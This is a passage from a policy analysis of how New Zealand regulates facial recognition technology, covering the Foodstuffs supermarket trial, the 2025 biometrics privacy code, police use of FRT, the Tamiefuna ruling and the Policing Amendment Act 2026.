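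*Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* had the better argument on that question. An organisation that ignored the position paper would not necessarily break the law. The office later conceded the general point in *Privacy regulation of biometrics in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2022), writing that guidance "can't change the requirements of the Privacy Act".

### The change of mind in 2022

That consultation paper came out in August 2022, ten months after the position paper. In it, the office took the preliminary view that its earlier approach was "not enough on its own", for several reasons. Biometrics were being used more often and in more varied ways, and public concern was growing. Māori had raised specific worries about bias, profiling and the capture of moko (traditional tattoos). Comparable countries had stricter rules, and falling behind them could damage New Zealand's reputation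 and trade. Clearer rules would help businesses and the people they scanned, and would put the office in a stronger position to act against offenders.

None of these reasons is a specific example of the Act failing. The reason about enforcement is the most telling, because it suggests that the flexibility the office had valued in 2021 also made the principles hard to enforce.

The office's paper cites the 2020 report three times: as an example of the calls for regulation, as a useful discussion of risk, and, alongside the Law Commission and the Privacy Foundation, as having recommended a code. So the office had read the report and took it seriously, but it did not say that the report had changed its views, and the citations do not show that it had.

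The consultation drew about 100 submissions. Most submitters thought further intervention would help, though some wanted only a clearer explanation of the existing law, according to the office's *Summary of public engagement one page overview* (2022). Kohere (2022), in *Why the Privacy Commissioner has done an about-turn on facial recognition technology*, reported that the Privacy Foundation wanted a code because biometrics posed a high risk to people and society. The industry group NZTech disagreed and asked for non-legislative measures to encourage good practice. The office said in December 2022 that it would explore a code. After consulting again, it announced in November 2023 that it would draft one, according to its page *Biometrics and privacy*.

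### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island, whose supermarkets include New World and PAK'nSAVE, was already using FRT while the Commissioner's office deliberated. In November 2022, the advocacy group Consumer NZ said the company had it in 29 stores and that no other major retailer was using it, as Kohere reported. (Kohere also wrote that the Dunedin store in the 2018 misidentification had not been using FRT at the time.) The office had to ask Foodstuffs for details of the 29 stores, and said it was not clear how FRT would keep staff and customers safe.

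The Commissioner recommended that Foodstuffs run a trial, then monitored it through a formal inquiry, according to the office's page on the *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The trial ran in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The analytics firm Scarlatti evaluated it, using a similar number of stores without FRT as a control group, according to a company release on Scoop, *Foodstuffs North Island's Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success*.

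The office described the trial's safeguards in *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Stores could put people on a watchlist only for seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence. They could not add anyone under 18 or anyone who seemed vulnerable, and they could not share their lists. Two trained staff had to check each alert. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the match score that triggered an alert from 90% to 92.5%.

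The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same people, and the system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches, leaving roughly three in ten unconfirmed.

According to Foodstuffs' *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, Scarlatti estimated that FRT had reduced serious harmful behaviour, including assaults and abuse, by 16%, or about 100 incidents. That is about four fewer incidents per store, or one fewer for every 2.3 million scans. Foodstuffs had put the number at 130 when the trial ended. It had also announced an 8% quarterly fall in retail crime, but that figure covered all its North Island stores, most of which were not in the trial, so it is weak evidence of FRT's effect.

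RNZ (2024) reported that staff approached nine people after mistaking them for people on the watchlist, and asked two of them to leave. About half of all alerts led to an approach, so roughly one approach in a hundred was to the wrong person. Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed all nine mistakes to human error and thought the benefits outweighed them. But that explanation is not very reassuring, because the human check was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

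One of the people misidentified, a woman named Solomon, told RNZ (2024) that she had never felt so powerless as when she had to explain in front of her son that she was not a thief. She thought nine people wrongly approached was a lot to accept for 100 incidents prevented. The company's general counsel, Julian Benefield, said Foodstuffs had a "moral and legal duty" to keep staff and customers safe. Both positions are reasonable, and comparing the two figures cannot settle the disagreement, because an assault is usually worse than a false accusation but the people falsely accused have done nothing to invite it. Foodstuffs also cited a survey in which 79% of respondents accepted FRT in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%, which suggests that most people's support hardly depended on whether the technology worked.

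In June 2025, the Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. The finding applied only to the trial, and Foodstuffs had to make improvements before expanding the system or making it permanent. Daimhin Warner, a privacy consultant, wrote in *OPC releases inquiry report on FRT trial* that the result was "not a green light" for other retailers.

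The inquiry left the question of bias open. The software came from overseas and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, so the office could not be completely confident that it worked fairly for Māori and Pacific people, according to its summary, *FRT Inquiry* (2025). Before the final results, Consumer NZ had complained in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that Foodstuffs had collected no evidence on whether its use of FRT was racially discriminatory. Webster told Foodstuffs to start monitoring the effect of skin tone. Doing this during the trial would have been better, because an evaluator was already in place.

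The trial is the best evidence for the 2021 position. It took place under the general Act, before any code existed, and the office still obtained strict safeguards. But this depended on a cooperative company and an attentive regulator, and the same Act had not stopped Foodstuffs from using FRT in 29 stores without any such evaluation. The office had also recommended the trial and given feedback on its safeguards before ruling that it was lawful. Lynch and colleagues had warned about this kind of conflict, although the safeguards might well have been weaker without the office's early advice.

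### The 2025 code

The Commissioner issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* on 21 July 2025. According to the office's page on the code, it took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for those already in use. In *OPC's biometric processing code is a major step*, Warner traced the code back through four years of consultation to the 2021 position paper.

The *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* binds businesses and public agencies that use software to verify, identify or categorise people by their bodies or behaviour. It does not cover health agencies' use of health information. Intelligence agencies are exempt from several rules, but police have no general exemption. The code also does not cover systems that rely mainly on human analysis, so a guard who compares faces with a sheet of photos does not have to comply.

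Rule 1 contains the main test. An organisation must have a lawful purpose, and biometric processing must be necessary for it. Processing is necessary if it works and no alternative with less privacy risk would work as well. The organisation must also adopt reasonable safeguards and have reasonable grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people. In judging proportionality, it must consider the privacy risk, the benefit and the cultural effects on Māori. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh it "to a substantial degree".

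This is much stricter than the general Act, which usually requires only that the information be necessary for a lawful purpose. Rule 1 also has no exception for law enforcement. The main concession is that an organisation that cannot yet show that its system is necessary may run a trial for up to six months, and for another six if the trial has not met its objectives. Some allowance is unavoidable, since it is hard to prove that a system works without using it. But a shop could scan its customers for a year with software that turns out not to work, as long as it has safeguards and can argue that the scanning is proportionate.

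Under rule 3, organisations must tell people clearly, before or when they collect biometric information, that they are collecting it, exactly why, and whether there is an alternative. They must also explain how long they keep the information, how to complain and whether their proportionality assessment is available. They do not have to provide an alternative or publish the assessment. They can skip the notice if giving it would defeat the purpose of the collection, or if skipping it is necessary to avoid prejudicing law enforcement by a public agency. Since May 2026, similar duties have applied to information that an organisation gets from someone other than the person concerned, with a later start for older systems.

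Rule 10 generally bars organisations from using biometrics to detect people's mood, personality, intentions or health, or to sort them by characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Organisations may estimate age, and may monitor tiredness or attention where this is necessary for safety, as with a truck driver. Other exceptions cover accessibility, serious threats, ethically approved research, and health information that the person has expressly agreed to. The code also excludes the detection of an obvious expression, so software may register that a customer is smiling but may not infer that she is happy, a distinction that may be hard to enforce.

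Shops will probably provide the first real test of rule 1. Bunnings, a hardware chain, and Woolworths, the rival supermarket group, were also using FRT in 2026. They cannot rely on the Foodstuffs result, because each must show that FRT is necessary and proportionate in its own stores. Retailers will no doubt present staff safety as a public benefit, which would spare them the harder test for private benefits. That argument seems right for assaults, but less so for shoplifting. Retailers must also address alternatives such as extra guards, because a 16% improvement over stores without FRT does not show that guards would have achieved less.

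### What became of the eight recommendations

The Commissioner acted on recommendation 7, the only one that needed nobody else's approval, because the Commissioner can issue a code without the government's consent, although Parliament may reject it. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner wrote in 2022 that it did not directly advise ministers on legislation and did not plan to focus on changing the Act in the short term.

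The code also implements much of recommendation 1. Biometric information now has its own definition and stricter rules, but the Commissioner created them, and a later Commissioner could amend or revoke them after consultation. The definition is narrower than Scotland's because it covers only information for automated processing. The security rule still requires only reasonable safeguards, although the paper called for more.

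Recommendation 2 fared worst. The code lets people find out what type of biometric information an organisation holds about them, see it and ask for corrections, but gives them no right to object, have the information erased on request or take it elsewhere. An organisation must not keep the information for longer than it needs it, but the organisation decides how long that is.

The code meets about half of recommendation 4. Organisations must now assess proportionality before they start, even when replacing an old system, but they do not have to consult the public, use independent assessors or publish a summary. Because of these gaps, the code also only partly meets recommendation 6. People learn that a camera is scanning them, but may not learn how often the system makes mistakes.

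The code leaves supervision to the Privacy Commissioner rather than creating the Biometrics Commissioner proposed in recommendation 3. "Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" had suggested the Privacy Commissioner's office as a possible home for that role. The code also leaves the Algorithm Charter, the subject of recommendation 5, unchanged, though agencies that signed the charter now have enforceable duties when they use FRT.

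On recommendation 8, the code restricts searching more than sharing. An agency that holds photos collected for another purpose must generally show that running FRT on them is necessary and proportionate, which should make speculative searches harder to justify. But agencies may disclose biometric information to each other when they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary for law enforcement, and the code does not require them to publish their sharing agreements.

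## Should police use be paused? Recommendations 9 to 15 and the response

The 2025 code applies to police, but Lynch and colleagues wanted much more than privacy rules for them. They thought FRT threatened human rights most in policing, because police have far more power than the people they watch, a match can lead to prison, and officers could use the technology to target particular groups. Police have not adopted live FRT, so the best-known recommendation has largely been met. The recommendations on legislation and the police photo database have had less success. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law that widens police powers to record people in public.

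### What the authors recommended

Recommendation 9 was a formal moratorium on live FRT by police. Police had already said they would not use it, but the report pointed out that this depended on the current leadership. According to the report, there was no case at the time for live monitoring of public places as a legitimate and proportionate policing tool. The report did not specify who should impose the moratorium, which is a significant gap because new police leadership could lift one that police had imposed on themselves.

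Recommendation 15 sets out conditions for lifting the moratorium. The state could use FRT in public places only for serious crime and in specific locations, with reasonable suspicion and independent authorisation. The recommendation does not specify whom police would have to suspect. Police can reasonably suspect everyone on a watchlist, but not everyone who walks past a camera, so requiring suspicion of everyone scanned would amount to a permanent ban. The recommendation probably means suspicion of people on the watchlist, since it describes how police might one day use the technology.

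Recommendation 10 was to consider a statute on how police collect, keep and compare biometrics, and a clear legal framework for facial images across government. The report quotes Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner for England and Wales, who warned that without legislation judges would make the rules, though most of them would rather Parliament did.

Recommendation 11 was to review the photos police hold. Under the Policing Act, police must destroy a suspect's photo after an acquittal or a decision not to charge. They may keep it after a conviction, diversion, some Youth Court orders or a discharge without conviction. *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* questioned whether police should keep these photos indefinitely, since they cannot keep all DNA profiles that long, and whether they should keep photos of children at all. It also called for police to publish the ethnicity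 of the people in the database.

The authors objected most to the photos of firearms licence holders. Police collect these to run a licensing scheme, but planned to search them when trying to identify suspects. The authors accepted that police might compare photos to catch a banned person applying for a licence under another name. But they thought general searches would be wrong, and possibly unlawful, because licence holders had given their photos for the purposes of the Arms Act.

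Under recommendation 12, police would need reasonable suspicion, or something similar, before searching stored images. Recommendation 13 would put independent members, including Māori, on a body overseeing the database. Recommendation 14 was for independent oversight of new technology and a clearer policy on it. After the Clearview AI test, police had begun requiring senior approval for trials. The authors welcomed this, but noted that the new guidelines left out the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the Crown, and most human rights other than privacy. They also found that the privacy assessment for the police's new photo system still treated the use of FRT in *Bridges* as compatible with human rights, although the Court of Appeal had ruled otherwise.

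### Accuracy, Māori and protest

The case for a moratorium rests partly on accuracy. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, often 10 to 100 times as many. The gap varied widely between developers, and the best algorithms have become more accurate since. The 2019 results are therefore a good reason to test any system that police want to buy, but weak evidence that a particular system in 2026 is biased. NIST did not report results for Māori, and Lynch and Chen's 2021 review for the police, *Facial Recognition Technology*, found no studies of accuracy on New Zealand's population.

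Māori could be wrongly matched more often than other people even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. They make up about a sixth of New Zealand's population but around half of its prisoners, so they are likely to be over-represented in police photos. Suppose half of the photos in a database are of Māori. If false matches are spread randomly across the photos, half of the people wrongly matched will be Māori, three times their share of the population. Better software would reduce the number of errors but would not change that proportion.

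The argument about protest is that people will stay away if they expect police to identify them. Lynch and colleagues cite the Law Commission, which warned in 2016 that frequent surveillance not tied to particular offences could make the public feel like suspects and discourage free expression. The Commission distinguished an officer filming an incident from citywide cameras linked to FRT and a police database, and suggested that the citywide cameras might need special authorisation. The effect on protest is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the people whom cameras kept away.

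### The case for police use

The best case for FRT is its use in searches after the event. Officers used to post pictures of unknown suspects on an internal noticeboard and wait for a colleague to recognise the face. A specialist team can now usually respond within a day or two, according to Amos's article for the Police Association, *Our place in the face race*. The software can also reduce hundreds of hours of video to a few clips, which helps police find children in abuse material, according to New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024). Police may also use it to look for missing people.

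Some uses of facial recognition help the person identified. The UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025) gives the example of a drunk man who cannot speak and has no identification. Officers photograph him, use a phone app to find his name and address, and take him home. But an officer could use the same app to identify anyone who preferred not to give a name.

There is less evidence for live FRT. Police in Western Australia scanned about 900,000 faces in three months of a 2026 trial and reported a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). The number of scans measures how much surveillance police carried out and doesn't show how much crime it prevented.

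New Zealand police could also point to their restraint. A 2020 internal review found their use of technology "reasonably conservative", and they have avoided live FRT since. But the Clearview test that prompted the review shows that a small unit can act less cautiously than the wider organisation.

### The 2021 review

In 2021, police commissioned Lynch and Andrew Chen, the University of Auckland researcher who had commented on the Clearview test, to examine how police used FRT and might use it in future. They had unrestricted access to police staff and documents, whereas the 2020 report had relied heavily on official information requests. They interviewed staff in 12 parts of the police, including the privacy team and the high-tech crime group, and met two companies that connect police to privately owned cameras. Interviewees could check the draft for accuracy.

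Lynch and Chen's terms of reference included "dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance", an odd task for independent reviewers, since it assumed the fears were unfounded. But their access to police makes their findings on current practice more reliable than anything the 2020 report could have offered. They found no evidence that police were using or formally planning live FRT. Existing and imminent uses were limited and fairly low risk, such as unlocking phones, matching identities in the new photo system and searching lawfully obtained footage. Police kept their photos in separate systems and had little or no ability to combine them.

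The review was somewhat more sympathetic to the technology than the 2020 report. It warned that a blanket ban would probably catch low-risk systems, and accepted that police have a duty to consider tools that could prevent crime. But it found very little evidence on whether live FRT worked or was worth the cost, and recommended that police continue to pause any consideration of it. The other nine recommendations were that police should:

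- review how they collect and keep facial images
- strengthen the ethical checks on buying technology
- keep overseeing systems after introducing them
- uphold the Treaty in partnership with Māori
- be transparent
- adopt a policy on surveillance in public places
- set guidelines for using other organisations' systems
- build a culture of ethical data use
- keep watch for new technology.

The main difference from the 2020 report is that all ten recommendations concern what police should do. None is for a statute, which is unsurprising in a review that police commissioned. Lynch continued to see a need for wider action. Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) quoted her as saying that New Zealand still had to deal with FRT across society "at a state level".

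Police accepted all ten of the independent expert review's recommendations in December 2021. In New Zealand Police's *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), they promised not to deploy live FRT and to consult the public before changing that position, and said they would continue their existing uses. The promise on live FRT met most of recommendation 9, but police could withdraw it. Amnesty International's *People have a right to privacy and freedom of assembly* welcomed the review but called for effective regulation. Chen later joined the police as a technology assurance adviser.

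### Police policy since 2024

The first detailed rules that police published on FRT date from August 2024. The policy states that the risks of live FRT outweigh its potential benefits in New Zealand, and that police will not decide to introduce it until they understand its effects and the views of communities. But it lets an officer of superintendent rank or above authorise a one-off live use in "rare and extreme circumstances" where there is an immediate risk to life. This exception is narrower than the uses contemplated in recommendation 15 but looser than the 2021 promise, and the authorisation comes from within the police. Police published a newer edition, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, in October 2025, and Amos's article from about that time still describes the exception.

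The policy treats a search as live unless there is a "significant delay" between capturing the image and processing it, but it does not define a significant delay. Police have continuous access to some third-party camera networks. Some of these networks have their own live FRT, but the policy states that police do not use it. An officer could take a still from one of these cameras and search it an hour later, and the policy does not make clear whether that search would be live. This shows why the 2020 report questioned the distinction between live and stored footage.

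For searches after the event, police must have obtained the images lawfully, and the search must be part of an active investigation or have some "other lawful basis". That last phrase makes the policy weaker than recommendation 12, although the rules seem stricter in practice. According to Amos, since June 2025 only a four-person team has been allowed to run these searches, and a supervisor must approve each request. The software produces a list of candidates, a trained examiner compares the faces, and a second examiner checks the result. Investigators can use a match as a lead but not as evidence.

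Police still search the photos of firearms licence holders, which "Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" specifically objected to. They also search photos of prisoners, returning offenders and child sex offenders. But the team does not search passport or driver licence photos, so police are following the most important part of recommendation 8.

The number of searches is small but appears to be growing quickly. Police ran 89 between March 2022 and early September 2024, or about three a month, according to RNZ (2024). The new team had run 98 by 19 September 2025. If it ran them all after starting work in June, the rate had risen to around 30 a month. The team has focused on serious crimes such as murder and sexual offences, but its managers hope to cover other crimes as it gains experience.

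Police oversee this through an internal committee on camera technologies, which receives yearly statistics. They have also set up an independent panel to advise on new technology, which meets part of recommendation 14. Recommendation 13 was for independent members to oversee the photo database, but the policy does not provide for any.

### The photographs of young Māori

While police were writing rules for searching photos, the Privacy Commissioner and the Independent Police Conduct Authority were jointly investigating how officers took them. RNZ had reported in 2020 that police in Wairarapa, a rural district near Wellington, had stopped young Māori in the street and photographed them. The inquiry reported in September 2022. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Policing and privacy can work together but not like this*, officers had taken photos "in anticipation" of possible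 future offending. The Commissioner found this unjustified where the photos were not necessary for a lawful policing purpose.

The problem went well beyond Wairarapa. The inquiry found that officers were "routinely taking, using and retaining photographs when it is not lawful", as quoted in the Green Party's dissent on the later Policing Amendment Bill. Police had also kept duplicate photos and fingerprints of young people in custody for longer than the law allowed, according to Biometric Update's *NZ police say they still can’t delete unlawful photos*. The inquiry treated a photo as a biometric record rather than a kind of written note, partly because police could analyse it with FRT.

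In 2021, the Privacy Commissioner issued police a compliance notice, a binding order to fix breaches of the Privacy Act. By mid-2026, police reported that they had met every requirement except deleting all the unlawful photos, which they could not do because their computer systems did not let them find them all. RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* puts the number of unlawful photos in the thousands and reports that most are of young Māori.

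*Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* assumed that the photos in the police's main face-matching system were lawfully held and examined whether police should search them. Outside that system, police held thousands of photos that they should never have taken and could not reliably find. This strongly supports recommendation 11. The FRT policy forbids searches of unlawfully obtained images, but police can apply that rule only if they know which images those are.

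### *Tamiefuna v R*

In April 2025, the Supreme Court considered the same practice in a criminal appeal. Police had stopped a car in Auckland at 4.20 one morning in 2019 for a routine check and impounded it because the driver had no licence. An officer photographed one of the passengers, Mahia Tamiefuna, on the footpath and saved a picture with his name in the police intelligence database. The officer was not investigating a particular offence, but the photos later became critical evidence in a robbery trial.

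The Supreme Court of New Zealand held that police had carried out an unreasonable search. The Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion but allowed the evidence. The Supreme Court excluded it, quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The majority found that there had been a search because of the combination of facts: police had in effect made the passenger leave the car, photographed him at fairly close range, and kept the picture with his name for some unspecified future use. It did not hold that every police photo taken in a public place is a search.

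The majority's reasoning helps people who want to challenge live FRT. The majority considered how police would use the photo as well as how they took it, which answers the objection that a face in the street is already visible to everyone. They also distinguished the photo from ordinary security footage, which does not generally target a named person, but FRT can turn such footage into a record of named people. The argument is much weaker for someone whose image a system scans, fails to match and immediately deletes, because the majority gave so much weight to police keeping the photo.

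On recommendation 10, the case shows that Wiles was right about what happens without legislation. An answer about one officer's photographs took more than five years, and it depends so heavily on the facts that police could reasonably complain of uncertainty.

### The Policing Amendment Act 2026

The government responded by widening police powers. In October 2025, Police Minister Mark Mitchell announced that Cabinet would change the Policing Act to let police collect and use images from public places (RNZ, *Fears of 'surveillance state', as police given right to photograph public*, 2025). Parliament received the bill in March 2026, and it became law on 24 September (New Zealand Parliament).

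New Zealand Parliament's *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026), as the Justice Committee sent it back to the House, allows police employees to record anyone in a public place, "by any means", for staff safety, the integrity of policing, intelligence or any other lawful police purpose. On private property where they are lawfully present, they may record whatever they can see or hear unaided. They may collect information for intelligence, a term the bill does not define, if they consider that the information "will or may" support police work. They may also record continuously for intelligence alone if this is reasonable.

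New Zealand Police's *The Policing Amendment Bill* (2026) argues that the recent rulings left officers less able than members of the public to take photos in public. Police could no longer routinely photograph gang members' associates, for example. The New Zealand Police Association's *Bill would restore frontline certainty* supported the change because officers would know what they could collect and keep. These complaints are fair, but police photos can go into an intelligence file, unlike those a private citizen takes.

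The government presented the bill as reaffirming what police had always been able to do. The Justice Committee recommended by majority that it pass, but acknowledged in its commentary that the bill "goes further than the law was understood to be" before *Tamiefuna*.

The Privacy Commissioner asked Parliament to drop the recording powers altogether. *Privacy Commissioner's submission to the Justice Committee on the Policing Amendment Bill* (2026) argues that existing law did not stop police from doing their job, and that the bill would probably affect Māori disproportionately. It also warns that victims of family violence might hesitate to call police if officers could record unrelated things in their homes. The Commissioner saw a case for a separate statute on police intelligence-gathering, with safeguards suited to modern technology, which is close to what Lynch and colleagues had proposed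 in recommendation 10.

The committee made some concessions, adding that the Privacy Act's four principles on collecting information still apply and that police cannot use the new powers to avoid getting a surveillance warrant. It seriously considered allowing regulations on storing, reusing and deleting what police collect, but decided against it after police advised that such rules would be expensive and could delay the new powers by at least two years. That argument is worrying because police could not find their unlawful photos. Labour opposed the bill partly because police had not shown that they could store and delete images properly.

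The bill authorises police to record faces in public but does not mention FRT or address comparing those faces with a watchlist, so live FRT would still have to satisfy the biometrics code and the right against unreasonable search. But anyone challenging live FRT would find it harder to argue that police had no legal authority to film. The bill could also affect searches after the event. The police's FRT policy depends heavily on images being lawfully obtained, and the new powers will make it lawful to take many more photos of people police have not arrested. Police could later make those photos searchable without a new law.

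Parliament has therefore legislated on collecting images, but not on keeping or comparing them, which recommendation 10 also covered. It did not adopt the retention limits raised in recommendation 11 either. Under the committee's version, the powers take effect six months after royal assent, in March 2027, and the minister must commission an independent review three years after that.
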